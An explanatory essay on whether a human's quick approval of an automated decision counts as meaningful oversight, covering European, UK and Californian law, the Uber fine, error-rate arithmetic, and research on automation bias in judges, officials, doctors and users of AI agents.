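Software that only selects people for a check is harder to classify. In August 2025, the Dutch authority wrote to the minister responsible for tax, urging the tax office to plan how it would test its selection tools against Article 22 (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). Earlier that year, a member of the Dutch parliament had asked whether European law was stricter than the authority's advice after SCHUFA (Tweede Kamer, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*, 2025).

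### Uber's drivers

Eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that staff on its risk team had looked into the cases and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court did not, because Uber hadn't shown what these employees knew or were qualified to judge. It concluded that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic, so the deactivations counted as automated and Uber owed the drivers an explanation. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, to explain automated decisions about its own drivers.

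In a much larger case, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over its conduct between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked drivers whose ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers lost their income from Uber. France's data protection authority, which had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. Uber has since stopped both violations.

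Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations. The company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human reviews and a chance for drivers to dispute a suspension. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

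Uber's point about disputes doesn't help it much under Article 22, because a chance to complain afterwards doesn't turn an automated suspension into a human decision. That chance is a safeguard an organisation owes when one of the exceptions lets it automate. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. At half an hour a driver, reviewing the 126 low-rating cases would have taken only 63 hours over the whole year, though fraud suspensions may have been far more common.

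The fine gives little guidance on how much human involvement would have been enough, because the authority found none. The 2023 judgment is more useful for the benefit agency. If a court reviewed an official's click, the agency would need evidence of what the official knew and did.

### What the Dutch authority expects of a reviewer

The Dutch authority tried to fill this gap with its guide, published as a draft in March 2025 and in final form that July. The guide sets conditions for the reviewers, the technology they use, the process they follow and the organisation around them. It isn't law, and the authority insists it isn't a checklist either. The Dutch government's summary, Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), describes the general aim as involvement that has a practical purpose and isn't merely symbolic.

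A reviewer needs more information than the software had. In one of the draft's examples, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer quickly notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary sum look like a sign of fraud. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers are not free to decide which facts matter. A benefits screen that showed only the proposal and an "approve" button would almost certainly not meet this condition.

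Reviewers also need room to use their own judgement, and software can discourage this even when nobody forbids it. The draft describes an interviewer who has the impression that a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but starts to doubt it because software has given the applicant's cover letter a precise score of 9. The authority thinks human judgement should have limits, since people have biases that software may lack. It also expects reviewers to be competent, which under the final version includes knowing enough about AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

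The conditions on technology are mainly about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The draft also covers the opposite problem, too much distrust of software. Designers have to consider how much data reviewers see, in what context and order, and how routine affects their attention. In the benefit agency, for example, an official who reads "refuse" before opening the file may then search it for reasons to refuse. The agency could show the file before the proposal.

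Process covers timing, workload, support and authority. An official who first sees a claim after the refusal letter has gone out is reviewing a decision that someone or something else has made. Even a well-trained official can't examine claims if there are too many of them. Authority means real power to override the software, which an employer can undermine without changing the software. The draft's example is an insurance claims firm that tells both its reviewers and the software's designers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often.

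Finally, organisations have to write down how human involvement works, train the people who do it and monitor the results. Digital Policy Alert notes that monitoring includes tracking how often reviewers override the software. Managers can use a rate near zero to decide where to check for rubber-stamping, but it isn't proof, for the reason given above.

The authority says that organisations can generally arrange meaningful involvement for software that follows fixed rules, such as comparing income with a published limit. These are also the decisions where a person has least to add. Meaningful involvement is harder to arrange with machine learning. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that organisations and experts who responded to the draft thought it impossible when the software's data and processes are incomprehensible. Some respondents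 pointed to techniques for explaining a model's outputs. If those explanations are poor, the official's review won't be meaningful, however much time or authority the official has, and the agency would have to treat the decision as automated or use a simpler system.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead applies its oversight duties to "high-risk" systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits. A supplier can avoid the duties for some tools that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not for tools that profile people.

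Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the system's output correctly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse an output and stop the system. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, thinks these rules are valuable because they make organisations ask what oversight consists of, not just whether a person is present. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

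None of this requires an official to approve each benefit claim. A supervisor who monitors the system and can stop it might satisfy Article 14 without opening every file, as long as that level of oversight is proportionate to the risks.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which matches people's faces or other bodily features against a database, usually at a distance and without their taking part. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, so the check may not apply in some of the situations where a false match does the most harm.

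Most of the benefit of a second check depends on the two people checking separately. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But if the second checker can see that the first has agreed, or both are looking at the same blurred photograph, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could be close to one in ten.

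Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to systems like the benefit agency's from August 2026, but the EU has amended the Act and postponed the date to December 2027. Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 and described them in *AI Act* (2026) as maintaining the law's main provisions. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

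The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, instead of a right that people hold. Member states resisted this change, and a Council note from April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the ban with limited exceptions.

The Council's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would loosen the exception for contracts. At present, someone refused a loan by software can argue that full automation wasn't "necessary", since a bank employee could have decided. Under the draft, that possibility would no longer stop the bank from relying on the exception.

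Article 22 remains unchanged for now. The Council announced its agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. The next day, White explained in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations could start only once Parliament had settled its own position. In mid-November, Turki (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, and reported a study for the European Trade Union Institute whose authors think the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

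### The United Kingdom's version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act has no list of conditions like the Dutch one, although ministers can add detail by regulation.

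Since 5 February 2026, people affected by a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement have had specific safeguards. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Samiul Huq, 2026) lists them as rights to information about the decision, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. (Samiul Huq is not the legal scholar Aziz Huq.) These safeguards don't apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced it.

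In a September 2026 report, which Crick quotes, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's conclusions are recommendations to the government and don't change the law.

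Samiul Huq looks for an answer in older law. In the 1970s a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep its grammar schools instead of carrying out a plan to replace them. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time and ordered it to carry out the plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. He knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't found out whether the council could manage without their cooperation.

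Samiul Huq argues that this duty to inquire also applies to officials who act on an AI recommendation. They must look into the facts of the case and, where they rely heavily on a system, into whether it is suitable and reliable. The benefit agency's official would therefore have to ask whether the claimant is entitled to the money, not just whether anything on the screen looks odd.

The duty to look into the software makes sense because its overall accuracy can hide a much higher error rate for some claimants. Suppose a tenth of the agency's 100,000 claimants have irregular earnings, and the software gets 23% of their claims wrong but only 3% of everyone else's. It would make 2,300 errors among those 10,000 people and 2,700 among the other 90,000, for a total of 5,000, and would still be 95% accurate overall. An official who knew only the overall figure would trust the software too much with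 a claim from someone with irregular earnings.

The agency would have to test the software for such patterns and tell its staff what it found. That seems a strength of the argument, since the duty falls on the public authority and one test can inform thousands of decisions. The argument's main weakness is that courts step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Samiul Huq thinks it is, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it becomes not to know how well the system works. No court has accepted his argument yet, and it would cover only public bodies, so it wouldn't have helped Uber's drivers.

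### Corroboration in California

In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. As SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes it, the law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must first have a person corroborate the output.

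To corroborate the software's output, the reviewer has to support it with other information, such as a manager's evaluations, personnel records, the worker's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. Simply agreeing with the software isn't enough. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told a US labour regulator that the company's warehouse system automatically generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon had fired about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore warehouse in just over a year. It later denied that it fired people through an automatic system, and said supervisors could override the process. That supervisors could override it is little evidence that they did, and SB 947 would require an employer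 in Amazon's position to do more than give them that power.

Even so, the corroborating evidence may not be independent of the score. If a supervisor writes a poor evaluation after seeing a worker's low score, and a reviewer then cites the evaluation to support the score, the employer has counted the same evidence twice. Interviewing the worker or finding out whether the scanner was faulty that week would be a better check.

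### The official's click

SB 947 covers only employers and their workers, and the EU and UK rules differ in force and scope, so no single test determines whether the official's click counts as a human decision. But the rules' conditions overlap a good deal.

| Condition | Where it comes from | How an official could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Dutch guide, Samiul Huq's duty to inquire, SB 947 | Sees the proposal but not the file, or doesn't know where the software tends to go wrong |
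| Competence | Dutch guide, AI Act | Knows the benefit rules but can't interpret the software's output |
| Time | Dutch guide, Crick | Has 72 seconds for a file that takes ten minutes to read |
| Independence | UK parliamentary committee, Dutch guide, the AI Act's two-person check | Looks only for reasons to agree, or has a manager who discourages payments |
| Power to refuse | Dutch guide, AI Act, SB 947 | Needs a supervisor's permission to reject a proposal but not to approve one |

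A single official with 72 seconds for each claim would very likely have too little time to review it, and so too little information, because they couldn't read the file in that time. In the EU, the agency's decisions would then be solely automated, and unlawful unless a law permitted them. In the UK, the agency would owe claimants the safeguards. If SB 947 covered benefits, the official's click wouldn't meet its requirements either, because the official would have corroborated nothing.

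A team of ten officials with 12 minutes per claim has a reasonable chance of passing the legal test. They would need to open the file, know which kinds of claim the software handles badly, be able to phone the claimant, and be free to say no without asking anyone. If they spent the 12 minutes rereading the software's summary, they would be no better placed to judge the claim than the official with 72 seconds.

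These tests establish only that a person was in a position to decide, not whether officials given good conditions correct mistakes. An official could satisfy every condition in the table and still make decisions slightly worse, as officials did in the agency's trial.

### Why a nominal reviewer can leave people worse off

Organisations have a reason to interpret "meaningful" loosely. Suppose the UK version of the agency openly automates its decisions, and one claimant in ten asks for human intervention. At half an hour each, those 10,000 requests would take 5,000 hours a year. Having an official click through all 100,000 claims at 72 seconds each would take only 2,000 hours. If the agency can pass the clicking off as meaningful involvement, it saves 3,000 hours a year and doesn't have to provide the specific safeguards. The same people are wrongly refused, but they lose the right to have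 someone review their cases properly.

The researcher Ben Wagner calls this "quasi-automation", which he defined in 2019 as including humans as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in a process that is otherwise fully automated. It can also harm the reviewer, who may end up in what another researcher, Madeleine Clare Elish, calls a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human operator takes the blame when the whole system fails. An official with 72 seconds per claim has their name on the refusal, even though they didn't choose the software or the workload.

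A token reviewer doesn't count as a human decision-maker in law, so the safeguards applied all along. But claimants first have to find out that the review was nominal. They can't tell from a refusal letter with an official's name on it that the official spent only a minute on the case, and the agency holds the records that would show it. In Uber's case, drivers complained in 2020 and the fine came in 2026, with an appeal still to follow. Claimants may still have ordinary benefit appeals and a right to see their data.

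Lawmakers could remove much of the incentive by tying safeguards to how far an organisation relies on software, whether or not a person takes part. The AI Act will partly do this once its high-risk rules apply, because people will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role even where an official made the final decision. SB 947 does this for dismissals. An employer that relied primarily on an automated system must tell the worker so in writing, even though a person corroborated the output, and the worker may then ask what data the system used.

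Under SB 947, adding a reviewer doesn't exempt an employer from giving notice. To avoid it, the employer would have to deny relying "primarily" on the software, which may not be hard, since managers can always say they considered other things. The notice also comes only after the decision, because the bill's sponsor dropped a requirement for advance notice after the governor vetoed an earlier version. Workers can't sue under the Act, and the penalty is at most $500 per violation, so a large employer that mislabels its decisions has little to fear unless the state chooses to enforce the Act.

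## How often people who approve automated decisions correct them

Human approval stops some of the software's wrong decisions and some of its right ones, whether or not the law counts approval as a human decision. Whether claimants gain depends on how many of each it stops, which an agency can measure.

### When a second look reduces errors

Let *e* be the software's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that officials catch, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. Out of *N* claims, officials remove *ehN* errors and add (1 − *e*)*fN* new ones. Sign-off therefore reduces the total only if

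*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

At the benefit agency's 5% error rate, the right-hand side is 95/5, or 19. Officials see 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so they reduce errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. Suppose they catch 40% of the errors and overturn 2% of the correct decisions. They remove 2,000 errors and add 1,900, so the yearly total falls from 5,000 to 4,900. If they overturn 3% of the correct decisions instead, they add 2,850 errors and the total rises to 5,850.

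For yes-or-no decisions, human sign-off reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the agency's trial, only 800 of 2,000 overrides were right, so sign-off introduced 400 more errors than it corrected.

More accurate software makes it harder for human approval to reduce the total number of errors. If the supplier cuts the error rate to 1%, the share of errors that officials catch must be more than 99 times the share of correct decisions they overturn. In 100,000 decisions, officials who catch 40% of errors and overturn 2% of correct decisions would remove 400 errors and add 1,980. The agency would then be better off without their approval, even though they are no worse at their jobs than before.

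Their time also costs money. At 15 minutes a claim, sign-off takes 25,000 hours a year, which would occupy 12.5 full-time officials. If it prevents a net 100 errors, officials spend 250 hours for each error prevented. At 30 seconds a claim, the total falls to about 833 hours, but it's hard to believe anyone could catch 40% of the errors at that speed.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but an agency might not want to. A wrongful refusal can make a claimant lose their home, while a wrongful payment costs the public some money. Officials who check only refusals can remove only wrongful refusals and add only wrongful payments. If the agency considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful payment, it needs only a third of the ratio it would need if it weighted them equally.

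The agency can also choose which claims officials see. For the 10,000 claimants with irregular earnings, the software is wrong 23% of the time, so the ratio needs to exceed only about 3.3. Officials with the same 40% and 2% rates would correct 920 errors and add 154, in 2,500 hours. Among the other 90,000 claims, where the software is wrong 3% of the time, they would correct 1,080 errors and add 1,746. If officials are equally good at both groups, the agency would do far better to give them only the first.

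### Experiments in which people have the final say

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer, much as someone does when signing off on an automated decision. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

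The average does not show how much the result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. This matters a great deal for sign-off because agencies mostly want to automate decisions that the AI makes better than people do.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Because the AI was wrong about 27% of the hotel reviews, participants would have matched its accuracy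 by overriding it about 2.7 times as often when it was wrong as when it was right, but they fell short of that ratio.

Most of those experiments used AI that is now old. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, which produces text and images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Still, two nearly separate sets of studies show the same pattern. The margins of error overlap, so the results don't establish that the shortfall has grown from 0.23 to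 0.35.

In some recent comparisons, AI was much more accurate than professionals. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports on a study, published in *Science* that October, in which the company's diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

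The study compared physicians with the system and didn't test them as reviewers of its diagnoses. But a physician who always replaced the system's diagnosis with their own would cut accuracy on the hard cases from 83% to 36%. To improve accuracy, a physician would have to recognise when the system was wrong, as it was in 17% of these cases, and then find the right diagnosis. Physicians might sometimes do this, perhaps by noticing that the patient had left something out, but these figures give little reason to expect it in general.

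### Judges and risk scores

In the best-known field trial, the software performed worse than the judges. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide shortly after an arrest whether to release someone without payment or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal record to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and the score leads to a recommendation. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the assessment.

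*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases to compare a judge's decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it, and in about 25% when the judge had. Seeing it did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. Following the algorithm alone would have led to worse decisions, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

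Nobody can observe what a person who got cash bail would have done without it. Because the researchers randomised who saw the score, they could estimate the difference in errors between the two groups without knowing the total in either. They could calculate only upper and lower limits for the errors of the score alone. Those limits were narrow enough to show that the score produced more false alarms than the judge, but the judge's overrides weren't reliably right either.

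A later trial in four Utah counties covered 9,855 cases. Judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, so the setting was closer to a benefits office. Figures in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) imply that judges who saw the recommendation still departed from it in about 52% of cases, compared with about 58% among those who didn't see it. When judges departed from the recommendation, they mostly required cash bail where it was for release. Imai and colleagues warn that raw figures like these can't show whether the judge or the recommendation was right. They also think risk scores predict the wrong thing, because they estimate what someone will do if released and not whether bail would change that behaviour.

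Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most did no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI advice in criminal courts, reports that the judges who beat the algorithm were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The sample had only 62 judges, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits the formula that a fact outside the software's data helps only if the reviewer knows how much weight to give it.

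Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, and see no evidence that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, the influence of one sentencing tool shrank over time. But judges are unusual reviewers, with high status, secure jobs and a professional habit of disagreeing with people. An official with a queue of 400 claims has fewer reasons to resist an automated recommendation.

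### Officials and discrimination

The Dutch experiments in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), more closely resemble decisions in the benefits office. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert.

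In a second study, of 904 people, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made no difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this pattern selective adherence. It makes sign-off a weaker safeguard because reviewers let through errors that match their prejudices.

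It did not appear in a third study, of 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the officials were wary after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. This is plausible, but nobody knows how long such wariness lasts.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. The overseers were 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed arithmetic and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained AI models to predict how well each person would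 do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models used neither characteristic.

Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, some with the generic AI's advice, some with the fair AI's and some with none. Those who had the generic AI knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. Without AI, participants favoured women on average. That bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality.

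Participants often disregarded the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant clearly above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. They overrode the AI too often to benefit from its accuracy but still followed it often enough to absorb its bias. An agency that tracked only the override rate would have missed this and judged its reviewers to be highly independent.

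A case from child welfare is more encouraging. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a hotline whose staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible mistreatment to investigate. Because of a glitch, the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, though nobody had told them about the glitch. They had taken the call and could look at the family's records, so unlike an official who sees only the software's summary, they had other grounds for a judgement.

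### Sign-off at work

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, 2023) uses internal records to describe a notorious case of fast approval at an American health insurer. Cigna's system flagged claims for tests or treatments that didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors signed off on the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

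Cigna disputed the account. It said that the system used simple sorting and no AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that refusals came after treatment, so nobody went without care. Even if that is true, a doctor can't examine a claim in 1.2 seconds. If most of the refusals were correct, that was because of the software's rules rather than the doctors' review.

People who use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, also approve automated decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these requests, and that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Judging whether users are careless would also require knowing what share of the harmful requests they refused.

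Many users of AI agents stop approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in, which may well be a better use of their attention.

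In war, a wrong approval can kill people, which can't be undone. When the US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams can work at once and planners may have studied some targets for months.

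One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The public has no account of what the person who approved this target saw, how long they had, or whether the warnings reached them. If the intelligence was out of date, an approver who checked the target against the same intelligence would have found nothing wrong.

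After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Even a written promise to keep humans "involved" wouldn't guarantee much oversight, because a person who approves a target every few seconds is also involved.

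### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the usual explanation, and there is clear evidence for it in some settings. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

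Read roughly as values of *h* and *f*, these results mean that the very experienced group caught 46% of errors and departed from 18% of correct suggestions. They would improve on an AI only if it was wrong more than about 28% of the time. The inexperienced group would need one that was wrong about half the time. (A mammogram rating has several categories, so the formula is only approximate here.)

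Automation bias can't be the only explanation, though, because judges and the Joint Research Centre's participants often ignored the advice. People can rely on software too much in some cases and too little in others, and both mistakes lower *h*/*f*. Reviewers need a way to tell these cases apart, since a general warning to trust the software less would probably raise both *h* and *f*.

Workload matters because every check takes time, even when there is no error to find. It is hard to keep looking carefully for errors that appear in only one claim in 20, or one in 100. Austin Clyde argues that human review at scale defeats itself, because if there were enough workers to review decisions faithfully, they could have made the decisions themselves (Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*). This overstates the problem, since checking can be quicker than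 deciding. If deciding a claim takes an hour and checking it takes 15 minutes, the agency still saves 75,000 hours a year. But Clyde's argument holds when a proper check means redoing the decision.

Incentives can push reviewers to follow the software's recommendation even if they doubt it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out that a recommendation provides information but can also become a default that is risky to depart from. A judge who releases someone despite a high-risk score will look reckless if that person commits a crime, while a judge who followed the score can cite it to justify the decision.

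The economist Alex Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for a mistake. That isn't necessarily bad, since judges who fear blame may otherwise jail too many people. But it means that a judge's agreement with a recommendation is weak evidence that the judge thinks it is right.

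Employers also shape reviewers' incentives. In the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants saw themselves as representing their company and put its interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A reviewer with those priorities will be more eager to catch errors that cost the employer money than errors that deny an applicant a job.

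Finally, reviewers may lose the skill they need to catch errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, it weakens sign-off in the long run, because reviewers get worse at catching the software's errors as those errors become rarer.

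### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the results are mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explaining the AI's output nor displaying its confidence made a significant difference. In their newer analysis, they found that people whose AI explained its output had a larger advantage over people working alone. They did not report a similar gain over the better of the person alone and the AI alone. That comparison matters when the software is already good. The Joint Research Centre's participants saw how much each characteristic counted towards an applicant's grade, and many still followed the discriminatory AI.

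In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before agreeing with an AI, for example by asking them to decide before they see its answer. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did, but people liked them less. Managers with a backlog will probably like them even less.

Dividing the work between people and software looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than those in which both did the whole task. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. At the benefit agency, the software could do the arithmetic, and an official could phone claimants whose payslips don't match their application. The official would then add information instead of guessing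 how good the software's information is.

Using less accurate software might make reviewers more alert. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their own performance. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters. This approach seems unwise for a benefits office, because raising the software's error rate from 1% to 5% would add 4,000 wrong decisions a year, and reviewers could not plausibly become alert enough to catch them all.

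The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out right. Collecting that feedback would help the agency too. It could add a few claims with known errors to each official's queue, much as airports show security staff images of fictional weapons, and have a separate team decide a random sample of ordinary claims from scratch. The agency would then know *h* and *f*, and whether to keep paying for sign-off.

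### Whether a signature still fixes responsibility

Someone might accept these numbers and still want human sign-off, even if it corrects nothing, because it gives claimants and courts a named person to question. An official who knows they may be questioned might also take more care.

Requiring an official's signature works if the official could have caught the mistake. An official who spent 15 minutes on a claim can explain what they looked at and why they approved the decision. If they spent 30 seconds, they can only say that the software proposed it, which the claimant already knew, so the signature identifies who approved the decision without giving the claimant an explanation.

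The official may then take the blame for a failure of the whole system, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". Clyde thinks the executives who design the review process should be held responsible instead. The policy scholar Ben Green, whom Wilson and colleagues quote, thinks requiring human oversight lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. Green would put the burden on institutions instead of individual reviewers.

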